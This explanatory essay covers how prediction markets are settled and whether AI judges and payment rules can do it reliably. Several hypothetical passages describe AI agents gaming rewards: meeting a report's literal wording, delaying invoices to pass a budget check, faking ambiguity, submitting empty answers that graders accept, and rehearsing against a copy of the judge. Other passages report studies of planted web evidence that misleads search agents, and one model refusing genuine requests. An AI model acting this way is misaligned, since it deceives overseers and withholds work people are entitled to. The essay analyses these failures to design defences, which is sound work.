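Nechepurenko matched the clarifications to requests for an answer to see when they came. A question gets a new request when the oracle resets it, so one clarification can match several requests. There were 1,711 matches. In 83% of them, the clarification came after the request was made but before anyone had proposed an answer. Newer versions of the software make the request when they create the question, so many of these clarifications probably reached markets that were already trading. In another 13%, the clarification came after someone had proposed an answer. In 51 of these, the oracle had already settled the request, though the timing alone doesn't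 show that the clarification changed a result.

Liu and colleagues recommend timely clarifications, along with explicit sources and rules for unusual cases. For example, if Polymarket had said in May whether an interim memorandum would count, traders could have bet accordingly.

If the same sentence had been published after the memorandum's release, it would have determined which traders won. Suppose Yes shares trade at 50 cents because traders are evenly split on whether the memorandum qualifies. A clarification that it does would push the price toward $1. Someone with 100,000 Yes shares would gain up to $50,000, although nothing had changed between the two countries. Anyone who saw the text an hour early could buy shares and make the same profit. People who write clarifications therefore need the same trading restrictions as people who resolve markets.

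A clarification also doesn't bind UMA's voters in practice. In the mineral-deal market, they ruled against Polymarket's clarification. Polymarket can then say the voters decided, and the voters can say Polymarket wrote an unclear question.

Nechepurenko suggests that, at a minimum, a market should store its original rules and every later change, show exactly when each change came relative to proposals and disputes, and state how it affects the existing rules. Traders could then check which rules applied when they bought their shares, though this wouldn't make a late clarification fair.

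### When the operator decides

Kalshi writes its contracts and has its own staff settle them, rather than leaving disputes to outside voters, under a rulebook overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Liu and colleagues rate this kind of system highly for the range of questions it can handle and for its ability to correct mistakes and prevent manipulation. The main drawback they find is the staff time each market requires. But they assume the operator can be trusted, which losing traders often question.

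After the 2026 Super Bowl, Polymarket and Kalshi both faced a dispute among traders over whether Cardi B's dancing onstage counted as a "performance". Polymarket decided that it did. Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

When a question has no good answer, refunding traders seems fair, but it can take more money than the exchange holds. Suppose Ann buys a Yes share for 40 cents and Ben buys the matching No share for 60 cents, so the exchange holds $1. Ann then sells her share to Carl for 80 cents. Refunding Ben and Carl in full would take $1.40, so the operator has to take back Ann's 40-cent profit or pay the difference itself. A central operator controls its customers' accounts and can do either.

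Refunds also give losing traders a reason to make a question look unclear. Someone who paid 70 cents for a share that is now worth 5 cents gains 65 cents if the operator gives up on finding an answer. UMA's Unknown verdict has the same weakness as an invalid market on Augur, but it accounts for only 2% of the votes that Liu and colleagues classified.

An operator's main advantage is accountability. Kalshi is a known company with a regulator, so an unhappy customer knows whom to complain to or sue, and an investigator can ask for its reasons. UMA's voters can remain anonymous and vote on markets they have bet on. Leaving decisions to them hasn't freed Polymarket of all responsibility, as the lawsuit over Strategy shows, but a losing trader in the Iran market said Polymarket ignored repeated requests to examine the ruling.

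The main disadvantage is that an operator judges its own wording. Kalshi's customers bet against one another, so the exchange needn't care which side wins, but it may want to please its biggest customers or avoid admitting that it wrote a bad contract. Outsiders know where that conflict lies, so a regulator can address it by banning staff from trading, requiring the exchange to publish its reasons, or sending appeals to someone outside the company. Conflicts among hundreds of anonymous accounts are much harder to police.

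This favors letting an accountable operator settle disputes over wording, provided that somebody independent can review its decisions. The Super Bowl case supports this view only weakly. Kalshi's refund let it avoid choosing a side but left traders without an answer to the question they had bet on. An outside vote makes more sense when the operator has a direct interest in the result, as with a contract about its own business.

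### True answers and correct answers

In all of these disputes, an answer can be true, in that it describes what happened, without being correct under the terms of the contract. The official answer may be neither true nor correct.

| Market | Question about the world | Question under the rules | Official answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky's suit | Did he wear a suit? | Did credible reporting agree that he wore one? | No |
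| Strategy's Bitcoin | Did the company sell any before the deadline? | In dispute: did it also have to disclose the sale by then? | No |
| Iran peace deal | Did the fighting end for good? | By June 15, had both governments signed, or confirmed signing, an agreement that declared a permanent end? | Yes |

The Iran market shows the difference most clearly. Calcalist describes continued attacks by both sides after the agreement, so the fighting had not ended for good. That doesn't make Yes wrong under the rules, because the contract was about what the agreement said, and countries can break agreements. In the Strategy market, the sale happened, but No could still be correct if the rules required disclosure by the deadline.

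The distinction is easy to lose when someone reuses the answers as data. Wen and colleagues treated UMA's decisions as ground truth when they scored language models on past disputes, so a model that agreed with most of the press about Zelensky's suit would count as wrong.

An AI agent rewarded for answers that count as correct under the rules may learn to satisfy the rules' wording without achieving their purpose. Suppose a developer wants a server permanently repaired and rewards the agent if its report explicitly states that the fault will not return. The agent can earn the reward just by writing that sentence. The Iran contract likewise depended on what a document declared.

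An agent can also exploit a rule about when evidence counts. A purchasing agent might have to stay within a monthly budget, which its developer checks against the invoices received by the last day of the month. The agent could order something on the 30th and ask the supplier to send the invoice on the 2nd. Every invoice would be accurate, and the agent would stay within budget as the check defines it. Strategy's late disclosure had the same effect on the market, although there is no evidence that the company intended this.

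Whether an agent learns to read literally depends on who grades it. A program that searches for a particular sentence applies the same literal test every time. UMA's three rulings weren't consistently literal. Literal readings of "consensus of credible reporting" in the suit market and "sell" in the Strategy market both pointed to Yes, but voters chose No each time. In the Iran market, they accepted the memorandum's use of the word "permanent". An agent trained on these results would have to learn the voters' habits, including their respect for earlier rulings, and might learn little about how to interpret a contract.

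A developer can fix unclear wording more easily than a market can, because changing a market's rules takes money from people who have already placed bets, and an agent in training has no bets to lose. The added sentence that ended the cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment worked much like an early clarification.

Developers can also discard ambiguous tasks, which is the equivalent of Kalshi's refund and can fail in the same way. If a developer throws out any attempt in which the instructions turned out to be unclear, an agent about to fail can avoid a low score by making them look unclear. The developer can prevent this by deciding which tasks are too ambiguous before seeing any attempts.

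## Can AI judges settle questions more reliably?

An AI judge has no tokens or bets of its own, and it can apply the same reading of the rules to every case. It settles a market by reading the contract's rules, gathering evidence and returning a verdict, often with reasons and a confidence score. Suppose the question is whether a minister resigned by June 30. A program might search the web for the question, collect ten articles and give them to a language model along with the rules. The model then answers Yes or No.

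The people who choose the model, write its instructions and run the search can all affect the verdict. The search matters most, because a model trained before June has no information about the resignation except the articles the search returns.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Kota tested AI judges on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. The markets had closed in May 2025 or later, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. For each question, GPT-5 Nano (listed as GPT-4o in the thesis's tables), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B received the same set of up to ten sources from a search engine.

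Working alone, the models were right 81.2% to 82.4% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 82.93%, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised it to 83.43%, which amounts to 12 more correct answers than the best single model gave. Answering No every time would have been right 59% of the time.

The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions, 79% of political ones and 58% of those about companies. Some errors came from the search results. None of the ten sources mentioned that the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season, and all three models wrongly answered that he wouldn't. When the question was whether the S&P 500 index would pass a certain level, the search returned only old forecasts, and the models took the lack of confirmation as evidence that it had not. They had to answer Yes or No, so they couldn't report that the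 evidence was insufficient.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), describes two similar tests. GPT-4o answered 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions correctly, including 99.7% of those about sports. These markets had each attracted over $100,000 in trading, according to Kota, so the press had probably covered them well. UMA's own AI resolver scored 75%, partly because it answered some questions before their deadlines. People who propose answers to UMA are right 98.2% of the time.

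The models in these tests were small or more than a year old by late 2026. Newer ones should misread evidence less often, and they may search again when an important article is missing.

### Why voting and debate helped so little

Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. If Kota's three models had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 91% of the time, and all three would have been wrong on about 7 of the 1,189 questions. They were actually all wrong on 114. The correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, ranged from 0.529 to 0.689. Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong.

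Their shared sources explain part of this, but the models also had similar habits. One question was whether the first budget bill of its kind to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes. The official answer was Yes. All three models concluded from the sources that the cuts would probably be that large, but they answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

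Kota also had the models debate. Each answered, read the other two models' reasoning and answered again. The final majority answer was right only 76.11% of the time, worse than any of the models alone. Kota argues that confidently wrong models persuaded the others to abandon correct answers. Debate had done much better in an earlier test on arithmetic, where a model can check each step of an argument.

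Kota's figures show that persuasion can't explain most of the drop. After reading one another's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Without these changes, the models would have scored about 75% to 76% each, so they were already doing worse than usual before the debate began. This may be because the debate used different prompts. So although the experiment is good evidence that this debate didn't help, it is only weak evidence that debating caused the drop.

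### Sending the hard questions to people

The models' disagreements were more useful than their votes because they showed which questions were hard. Kota divided the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Average confidence | Questions | Majority correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | High | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
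| All agree | Low | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Two against one | High | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Two against one | Low | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

An operator could settle the first group automatically and send the rest to people. This would cover 47% of the questions and leave 12 wrong answers among the 563. Settling every unanimous question automatically would cover 82% but leave 114 wrong answers. Kota set the confidence cutoff using these same questions, so results on new ones could differ.

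Such a system would save work but probably wouldn't be more accurate than people alone. If people were right on 98.2% of the 626 remaining questions, they would make about 11 mistakes, bringing the system's total to 23. People answering all 1,189 questions at the same rate would make about 21. Both totals would probably be higher in practice, since questions that are hard for the models may also be hard for people.

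### Agreement with past votes

Wen and colleagues tested AI judges on harder cases, 259 disputed Polymarket markets that UMA had already settled. Five models searched the web and answered each question three times, and the researchers took each model's most common answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 89.58% of the markets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.03%, and a search version of GPT-4o on 71.43%. Consistency also varied, with Qwen Max giving the same answer all three times on 96% of the markets and the standard GPT-4o on 64%.

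These figures measure how often the models agreed with UMA's voters, who may have been wrong. If the voters were wrong on 10% of these markets, DeepSeek's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of their mistakes it shared. In that case, a judge that copied every vote would score 100%, higher than the 90% scored by a judge that was always right. If a few large holders had controlled every vote, the judge that best reproduced their decisions would score highest.

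The models may also have seen the answers. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing in the search tool enforced this, so a model could have found a news report about the vote.

A better test would score the models against the conclusions of people who read the rules and the evidence without knowing UMA's verdicts. Kota's results have a milder form of the same problem. Kalshi's staff supplied the official answers, but most of those questions were probably less contentious.

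### Evidence planted to fool the judge

Neither study planted false evidence, and Kota acknowledges this as a limitation. An accuracy of 97.87% on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how accurate the judge would be when somebody could make a million dollars by misleading it. Other researchers have measured how false web pages affect AI systems that search for information, though mostly on tasks other than settling markets.

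The closest study, *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), tested forecasters on 500 resolved questions, adding fabricated articles to a collection of 17.4 million real news articles. A single fabricated article moved 56% of the forecasts it targeted from one side of 50% to the other, and five articles moved between 69% and 73% of them. Adding neutral articles also flipped some forecasts, so the false content accounts for about 46 to 50 percentage points of the effect of five articles. One forecaster's estimate of the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%.

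These forecasters used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even without fabricated articles, they did worse than someone who gave every question the same 15% chance. But their mistakes suggest what to look for in better models. They gave an article the same weight whether its label named a major news agency or an obscure site. They also rated fabricated articles as more relevant than real ones, because the fabricated ones addressed the question directly. A stricter relevance filter therefore removed more real articles than fake ones and made the forecaster easier to mislead.

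Larger models varied widely in how often false pages misled them. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on requests for advice about health, finance, law and computer products. They put false pages at or near the top of the search results and counted how often a model recommended what the pages promoted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did 31.4% of the time.

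Hidden instructions to the model worked in 0.3% of cases on average. False evidence was much more effective. The success rate was 14.2% for a page that imitated an authoritative institution, 24.8% for several apparently independent pages that agreed with one another, and 37.2% for a fake authority backed by pages citing it. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeating one source made little difference, but increasing the number of apparently independent sources from one to three raised the success rate from 39% to 77%. A judge that has learned to ignore instructions in web pages can therefore still be misled by pages that only make false claims.

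Newer models did worse in a different test. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed pages about invented brands into a collection of real pages and asked ten models for shopping advice. The researchers presented the same false claims in three increasingly persuasive ways, and in half the runs they also warned the model to be careful about what it read. The table shows how often three of the models recommended an invented brand after seeing a false page.

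| Model | Warned? | Bare claim | Claim within a guide or review | Claim with apparent supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | No | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

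The warning helped Claude and Kimi but made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all ten models, agents found independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs with the warning, up from about 2% without it, so most still didn't check. Reasoning before answering also helped the two models tested this way.

A model that resists every attack in one test may not resist those in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score and Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse, but this doesn't show that the newer model is easier to fool, because Bi and colleagues used different products and pages and also counted lukewarm recommendations such as "worth considering".

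An attacker may be able to add text to an existing page instead of creating one. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied open-source agents that run many searches and write a report. For many topics, the agents kept returning to the same few pages that anyone could edit or comment on, such as forum threads. The researchers simulated adding a short text to one of these pages. When a search returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned what it promoted. The researchers couldn't run the full test on commercial systems, but they found that 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research were to pages that anyone could edit or comment on.

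None of these rates applies directly to settling a market. A judge deciding who won an election will find thousands of true reports, so a few false pages should matter little. The risk is greater when there are few reports, for example about whether a small company signed a contract. The person with the most to gain may also be the source of those reports.

### Empty answers that pass

Model graders used in training can also fail in a simpler way, by accepting answers that contain no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed this when a training run went wrong, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. A language model was grading the agent's answers by comparing each with the correct one. The answers had shrunk to short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, with nothing after them, and the grader kept marking them as right.

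The researchers then tried ten such responses, including single punctuation marks, on other graders. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51%, and GPT-4o 10%. Claude 4 and OpenAI's o1 accepted them less than 1% of the time. Neither taking the majority of several verdicts nor having the grader reason first was a reliable defense.

A grader that rarely accepts empty answers can still be unsafe for training. Suppose it accepts a certain empty phrase 4% of the time. An agent that answers 30% of its questions correctly has no reason to switch to that phrase. But on questions it answers correctly only 1% of the time, the agent would get four times as much reward by using the phrase. A test that averages over many phrases can also miss the one that works. On the general questions, Claude 4 accepted empty phrases 0.7% of the time on average,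 but it accepted one of them 4.1% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training a grader on 20,000 extra examples of opening sentences labeled as wrong. In most tests, the new grader accepted almost no empty answers, and its grades still closely matched people's on ordinary answers. The fix covers only the kind of failure the researchers had found. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes another, in which breaking words up with extra characters makes a judge less likely to detect harmful content.

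### When the judge resembles the agent

A developer may well use the same model, or two closely related models, as agent and judge. The agent may then produce arguments that the judge rates as convincing, even if it has not learned to exploit the judge.

Chen and colleagues found some evidence that models tend to overrate their own answers when false pages have corrupted them, and these are the answers a judge most needs to catch. They asked models to rate the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1, and had GPT-5.4 mini rate the same answers as an outside auditor. When false pages had corrupted an answer, the model that wrote it gave it an average of 0.609, compared with the auditor's 0.297. When the false pages had not corrupted the answer, the ratings were much closer, at 0.796 and 0.747, so a general bias toward their own answers doesn't fully explain the larger gap.

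The study had a similar problem, because GPT-5.4 mini judged all 13 models tested, including itself. It came second. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample of the same answers, and its verdicts all matched GPT-5.4 mini's.

Using a judge from another company is of limited help. DeepSeek and Llama come from different companies, but their errors were the most correlated of any pair in Kota's study. Lu and Zhang found that articles written by a Qwen model were about as effective against a forecaster based on Llama as against one based on Qwen. Models from different companies may be trained on much of the same text and swayed by the same things.

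Sharing a model with the judge also lets an agent practice. If the agent can run a copy of the judge, it could write many drafts and submit only one that passes, much as it could run an unreliable test many times and submit only a lucky pass.

### What the safeguards can do

Fixing the model and its instructions before trading starts prevents an operator from trying several prompts after the event and keeping the answer they like. Allen and colleagues describe three ways to show that the operator ran the promised model. Special hardware can certify the computation, a mathematical proof can accompany the result, or outsiders can challenge a wrong result and have the operator fined. But none of these measures would have exposed the apparent tampering at the Paris weather station.

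Publishing the judge also lets attackers practice on it. An operator could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the instructions and release the text after the verdict. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the instructions but lets anyone check later that the released text matches. Traders would then know less about how the judge will read the contract. Secrecy is also less useful in training, where an agent learns about the judge from the rewards it receives.

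Using several judges is worth the small cost, mainly because their disagreements can flag hard questions. UMA's AI resolver cost about half a cent per question, according to Kota. But if the judges share search results, one false page can mislead them all, so each should run its own search, preferably with a different search engine. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting agreement among copies of one model as a single source.

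Restricting the judge to approved sources keeps out most planted pages. When Lu and Zhang limited a forecaster to the 2,000 most common publishers, articles from unknown sites no longer had any effect. Falsely labeling the same articles with approved publishers' names restored the full effect, so the system has to verify where an article came from rather than trust its label. Zhang and colleagues found that excluding pages anyone can edit blocked their attack but made the reports worse. A short list of sources also makes the judge more likely to miss a true report, as with Glen Powell, and brings back the risk of tampering with a listed source.

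A very suspicious judge creates problems too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten requests about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, even when all the search results were genuine. In eight of the ten, it denied that the program or its add-ons were legitimate. If an AI judge behaved the same way, a trader betting on No might profit by publishing clumsy forgeries supporting Yes, to make the judge dismiss the true reports too.

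Sending doubtful cases to people is the most useful of these safeguards, but under Kota's rule a successful attack can prevent that review. If a false page misleads two of the three models, their disagreement sends the question to a person, but if it misleads all three and they are confident, the system settles the question automatically. So although the models' confidence is a good guide to which questions are naturally hard, it is a poor way to detect tampering.

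Operators can let anyone challenge a verdict before it becomes final, as UMA does with its proposers' answers, or require a person to review every market above a certain size. Neither safeguard depends on how uncertain the models are. Allen and colleagues suggest letting AI settle only markets with small payouts, where a mistake does limited harm and attackers have little to gain by planting evidence. *Evidence Markets* (2026), which proposes paying traders for evidence that an AI judge approves, would also let people dispute verdicts, but concedes that the judge remains a central point of failure.

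Chen, Peng and colleagues also propose testing each judge on fabricated and conflicting sources before using it, and barring anyone who trades in a market from judging it. An AI judge doesn't trade, but the people who control its search and instructions might, so the ban should cover them.

In training, no losing trader will challenge a wrong verdict, so a developer has to look for mistakes by having people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts. At the 2.1% error rate of Kota's most reliable group, a sample of 50 verdicts would have a 66% chance of including at least one mistake. If the agent had learned a trick that worked in a fifth of its attempts, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include a verdict that the trick had affected.

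## Can payments make honest evidence the best strategy?

People can check an AI judge's verdicts only if they can find the right answers themselves. Economists have designed payment rules for cases where nobody can do that, or where doing it every time would cost too much. Some pay people according to how their reports relate to one another. Others base the reward on something the agent cannot influence.

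### Paying for reports that predict other reports

The simplest rule pays two graders when they agree, but this discourages a grader who finds something unusual from reporting it. Suppose two graders check software patches, and each finds a fault in 25% of them. The second grader finds a fault 40% of the time when the first does, and 20% of the time when the first does not. A grader who has found a fault therefore expects the other to report none 60% of the time, and earns more by reporting no fault.

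*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed treating each report as a forecast of another person's report and scoring it with a proper scoring rule. In the example, the system treats "fault" as a 40% forecast that the other grader will report a fault, and "no fault" as a 20% forecast. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a grader who has found a fault expects a score of 0.24 by reporting it and 0.28 by hiding it. A grader who has found nothing expects 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by inventing a fault. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, since no grader gains by lying if the others are honest.

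If the other graders are not honest, the rule can reward laziness. Suppose everyone else reports "no fault" on every patch without looking. A grader who does the same scores 0.04 each time, where lower is better, while one who reports a real fault scores 0.16. The lazy graders also do better than honest graders would, who average 0.18.

Miller and colleagues show that larger payments can encourage effort, but they may have to be very large. When the other grader is honest, someone who always writes "no fault" averages a Brier score of 0.19, only 0.01 worse than someone who checks. If checking a patch takes $1 of work, a full point of Brier score must be worth more than $100 to make checking worthwhile.

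The system also needs the 40% and 20% figures in advance. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this by also asking people to predict how others will answer. Answers score highly if they turn out to be more common than the group predicted. With many graders per patch, a grader who has found a fault expects 40% of the others to report it. The 40% who report it would predict 40%, and the other 60% would predict 20%, so the average prediction would be 28%. "Fault" should therefore be more common than predicted, and reporting it should earn a high score even though it is a minority answer. UMA's voters, by contrast, lose money when they are in the minority.

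Lazy agreement remains a problem for all these rules. The most common remedies give people many similar tasks and use the statistical relationships between their reports (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*). One such rule could pay two graders according to how much more often they agree on the same patch than on different patches. Graders who always write "no fault" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest graders agree 70% of the time on the same patch and 62.5% of the time on different patches, so they are paid for the difference of 7.5 percentage points.

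However, this remedy fails when both graders judge by length. If half the patches are long, they always agree when grading the same patch but only half the time when grading different patches. That gap is 50 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the honest graders.

### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates the probability that one of them would write the answer it did. The expert then reads a second model's answer and estimates again. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. An answer that raises the probability from 1% to 4% scores 1.39, and a misleading answer that lowers it from 1% to 0.5% scores −0.69. An answer that gives the expert no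 new information scores zero.

The researchers prove that honest answering is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers relate, and that no other equilibrium pays any of them more. When beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for a large and varied group. The proofs don't cover models that collude.

To test the method, Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of the ordinary model, one instructed to deceive, then answered questions from a set of 37,079. An expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the training used no correct answers. Training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked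 less well.

Small experts often did better than large ones. When an honest and a deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same questions, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert gave the honest copy the higher score 80% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to a weak expert being unable to work out the answer itself and so depending more on what it reads. But a 7-billion-parameter expert favored the honest copy 74% of the time, so the pattern is uneven. A developer would have to test each expert on questions with known answers, as the researchers recommend.

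The method is also less reliable when many participants deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more of the four participants deceived. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher, but results were mixed when three of the four deceived. This matters in training because copies of one agent are likely to have learned the same tricks.

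The correlation between a model's scores and its accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Whether a minister has resigned is more like a general-knowledge question than a mathematical one. The largest model in the study, Llama 3.1 405B, dates from 2024, so it is unclear how well the method would work on current models.

At best, peer prediction makes models report what they believe, so it gives no protection against false evidence that they all believe. If all the models have read the same forged article, a model that repeats the article's claim helps the expert predict the other answers and earns a high score.

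### Letting a later forecast settle the market

Srinivasan and colleagues turn peer prediction into a market that needs no outside resolver. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the true outcome. If a trader moves the forecast from p to q and the final forecast is r, the trader earns

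r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A trader who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 80% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything, so this lazy agreement pays less than honesty.

A trader near the end could influence the final forecast, and she would want to push it toward 0% or 100% because two matching confident forecasts score better than two uncertain ones. The last k traders therefore receive a flat fee, so every trader whose pay depends on the final forecast is followed by at least k others. If those later traders bring their own information, an early exaggeration has little effect on the final forecast.

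The number of later traders required can be large. The researchers' formula gives an upper limit on the gap between what a trader believes and what she expects the final forecast to be. If each trader has one piece of private information that points the right way 70% of the time, the formula requires 45 later traders to guarantee a gap of less than one percentage point. If the information is right only 60% of the time, it requires 149. Fewer might be enough in practice, but a quiet market would struggle to attract even 45.

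The proof assumes that traders start with the same beliefs and that, given the true answer, their private information is independent. If many traders read the same forged article, the second assumption fails, and later traders repeat the mistake instead of reducing its effect. A forgery in the market on the Bitcoin documentary could mislead traders only until the film came out, but in a self-resolving market, a forgery that traders still believed at the close would also determine the payout. The operator could choose people it trusts as the last k traders, but those people would then be resolving the market.

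There is little practical evidence that self-resolving markets work. Srinivasan and colleagues describe experiments with related payment rules as limited, with mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real outcomes, so their accuracy doesn't show that a self-resolving market works.

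### Paying for the evidence itself

*Evidence Markets* proposes a market in which traders can submit a forecast, evidence or both. It uses a logarithmic scoring rule multiplied by a number β that falls as the collected evidence improves. Because the logarithm of a probability is negative, a smaller β means a smaller loss.

Suppose the market forecast is 50%, and a trader leaves it there but submits evidence that lowers β from 100 to 98. The trader earns 2 × 0.69, or about $1.39, whatever happens. If the forecast were 90%, the expected payment would be only $0.65, so the same evidence earns more when the market is uncertain. As long as the measure of quality treats both sides alike, the payment doesn't depend on which side the evidence favors. This gives the trader a reason to present unfavorable facts, which the salesman in Milgrom's model didn't have.

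If an outside event settles the market, a trader does best by submitting all their evidence. It is harder to make that the best strategy when the evidence itself settles the market, because a trader can then change the result by leaving something out.

In that version, the market closes once it has K pieces of evidence. It calculates the fraction supporting each outcome and then draws the winner at random, giving better-supported outcomes a higher chance. A number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favors them. An outcome's chance is proportional to exp(θ/τ), where θ is the fraction of the evidence that supports it. The paper proves that a trader who holds |E| pieces of evidence and withholds some of them changes her own belief about the result by at most

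|E| / (τK).

This is the total change across all outcomes, so with two outcomes each probability moves by at most half as much.

Suppose a trader holds 10 of the 100 pieces needed, and the operator wants to limit the change to 0.01. The temperature must then be 10. The table shows how this temperature affects a two-way contest in which 90% of the evidence supports one side.

| Temperature (τ) | Largest change from withholding | Chance that the better-supported side wins |
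|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 99.97% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 52% |

At a temperature of 10, withholding or submitting evidence has almost no effect. The stronger side can have a 99% chance with the limit still at 0.01 only if no trader holds more than about one in every 570 pieces of evidence.

*Evidence Markets* replies that whoever set up the market can ignore the draw and read the evidence directly, which will show the 90% to 10% split if traders have submitted everything. This works for someone who wants a collection of evidence, such as test questions for comparing language models, the paper's main example. It doesn't help someone who wants an informative price. At a temperature of 10, the chance of either outcome always lies between 47.5% and 52.5%, however one-sided the evidence is, so an honest forecast must stay in that range too. The fraction also counts every accepted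 piece equally, so ten vague news reports would outweigh one signed treaty.

### Fabricated evidence

The theorem assumes that traders may withhold evidence but can't forge it. An AI judge is responsible for detecting forgeries, and its method depends on how the market resolves.

When the evidence settles the market, the judge accepts or rejects each piece. Traders can then bid for the right to challenge the decision by putting up a stake. The winning bidder writes a counterargument, and the same judge decides again. The challenger gets the stake back with a small reward if the judge reverses the decision, and loses it otherwise. But in the basic design, a trader loses nothing when the judge rejects her forgery, so she can keep trying. The paper suggests requiring a stake for submissions as well.

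The paper explains why it doesn't use peer prediction for this job. Reviewers who already hold shares would approve only evidence that helped their own side. Those who planned to trade later would reject all evidence, because accepted evidence lowers β and leaves them less to earn.

When an outside event settles the market, the judge instead measures the quality of evidence by how much reading it changes the judge's forecast. A good judge should ignore false claims, but one that believes them will pay more for a forgery that changes its forecast a lot than for a true report that changes it a little. Lu and Zhang's fabricated articles raised one forecaster's estimate from 15% to 95%. Under the proposed formula, evidence with that effect would have a quality of 1.61, while a true report that raised the estimate from 15% to 20% would have a quality of 0.009. The paper that proposes this formula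 has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often current models would make the mistake of rewarding forgeries this way.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody reads

A different approach is to prevent the agent from influencing the outcome that determines its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this to an AI system that only answers questions, which they call an oracle. In a small, random share of cases, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward.

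The oracle then gains nothing from an answer that changes its readers' behavior, because it earns nothing for answers that people read. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run, for example, could cause one. If the chance of a run is 20% when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle's best answer is 20%, and it has no reason to announce that a run is certain.

The drawback is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 attracted investors and customers and raised its profit to 7.8. The network learned to predict profits accurately when its forecasts went unread, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. This kind of error can be useful in a warning, because a forecast of what will happen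 if nobody hears it shows people what to prevent.

This design also requires that people leave some real answers unread. If 1% of answers go unread, 10,000 questions provide only 100 training examples. For a question such as whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must still carry out the treatment in those cases, or there will be no outcome to score. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict what they would do with the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids the need for real unread answers by having the agent plan in a model of the world where nobody sees its answer.

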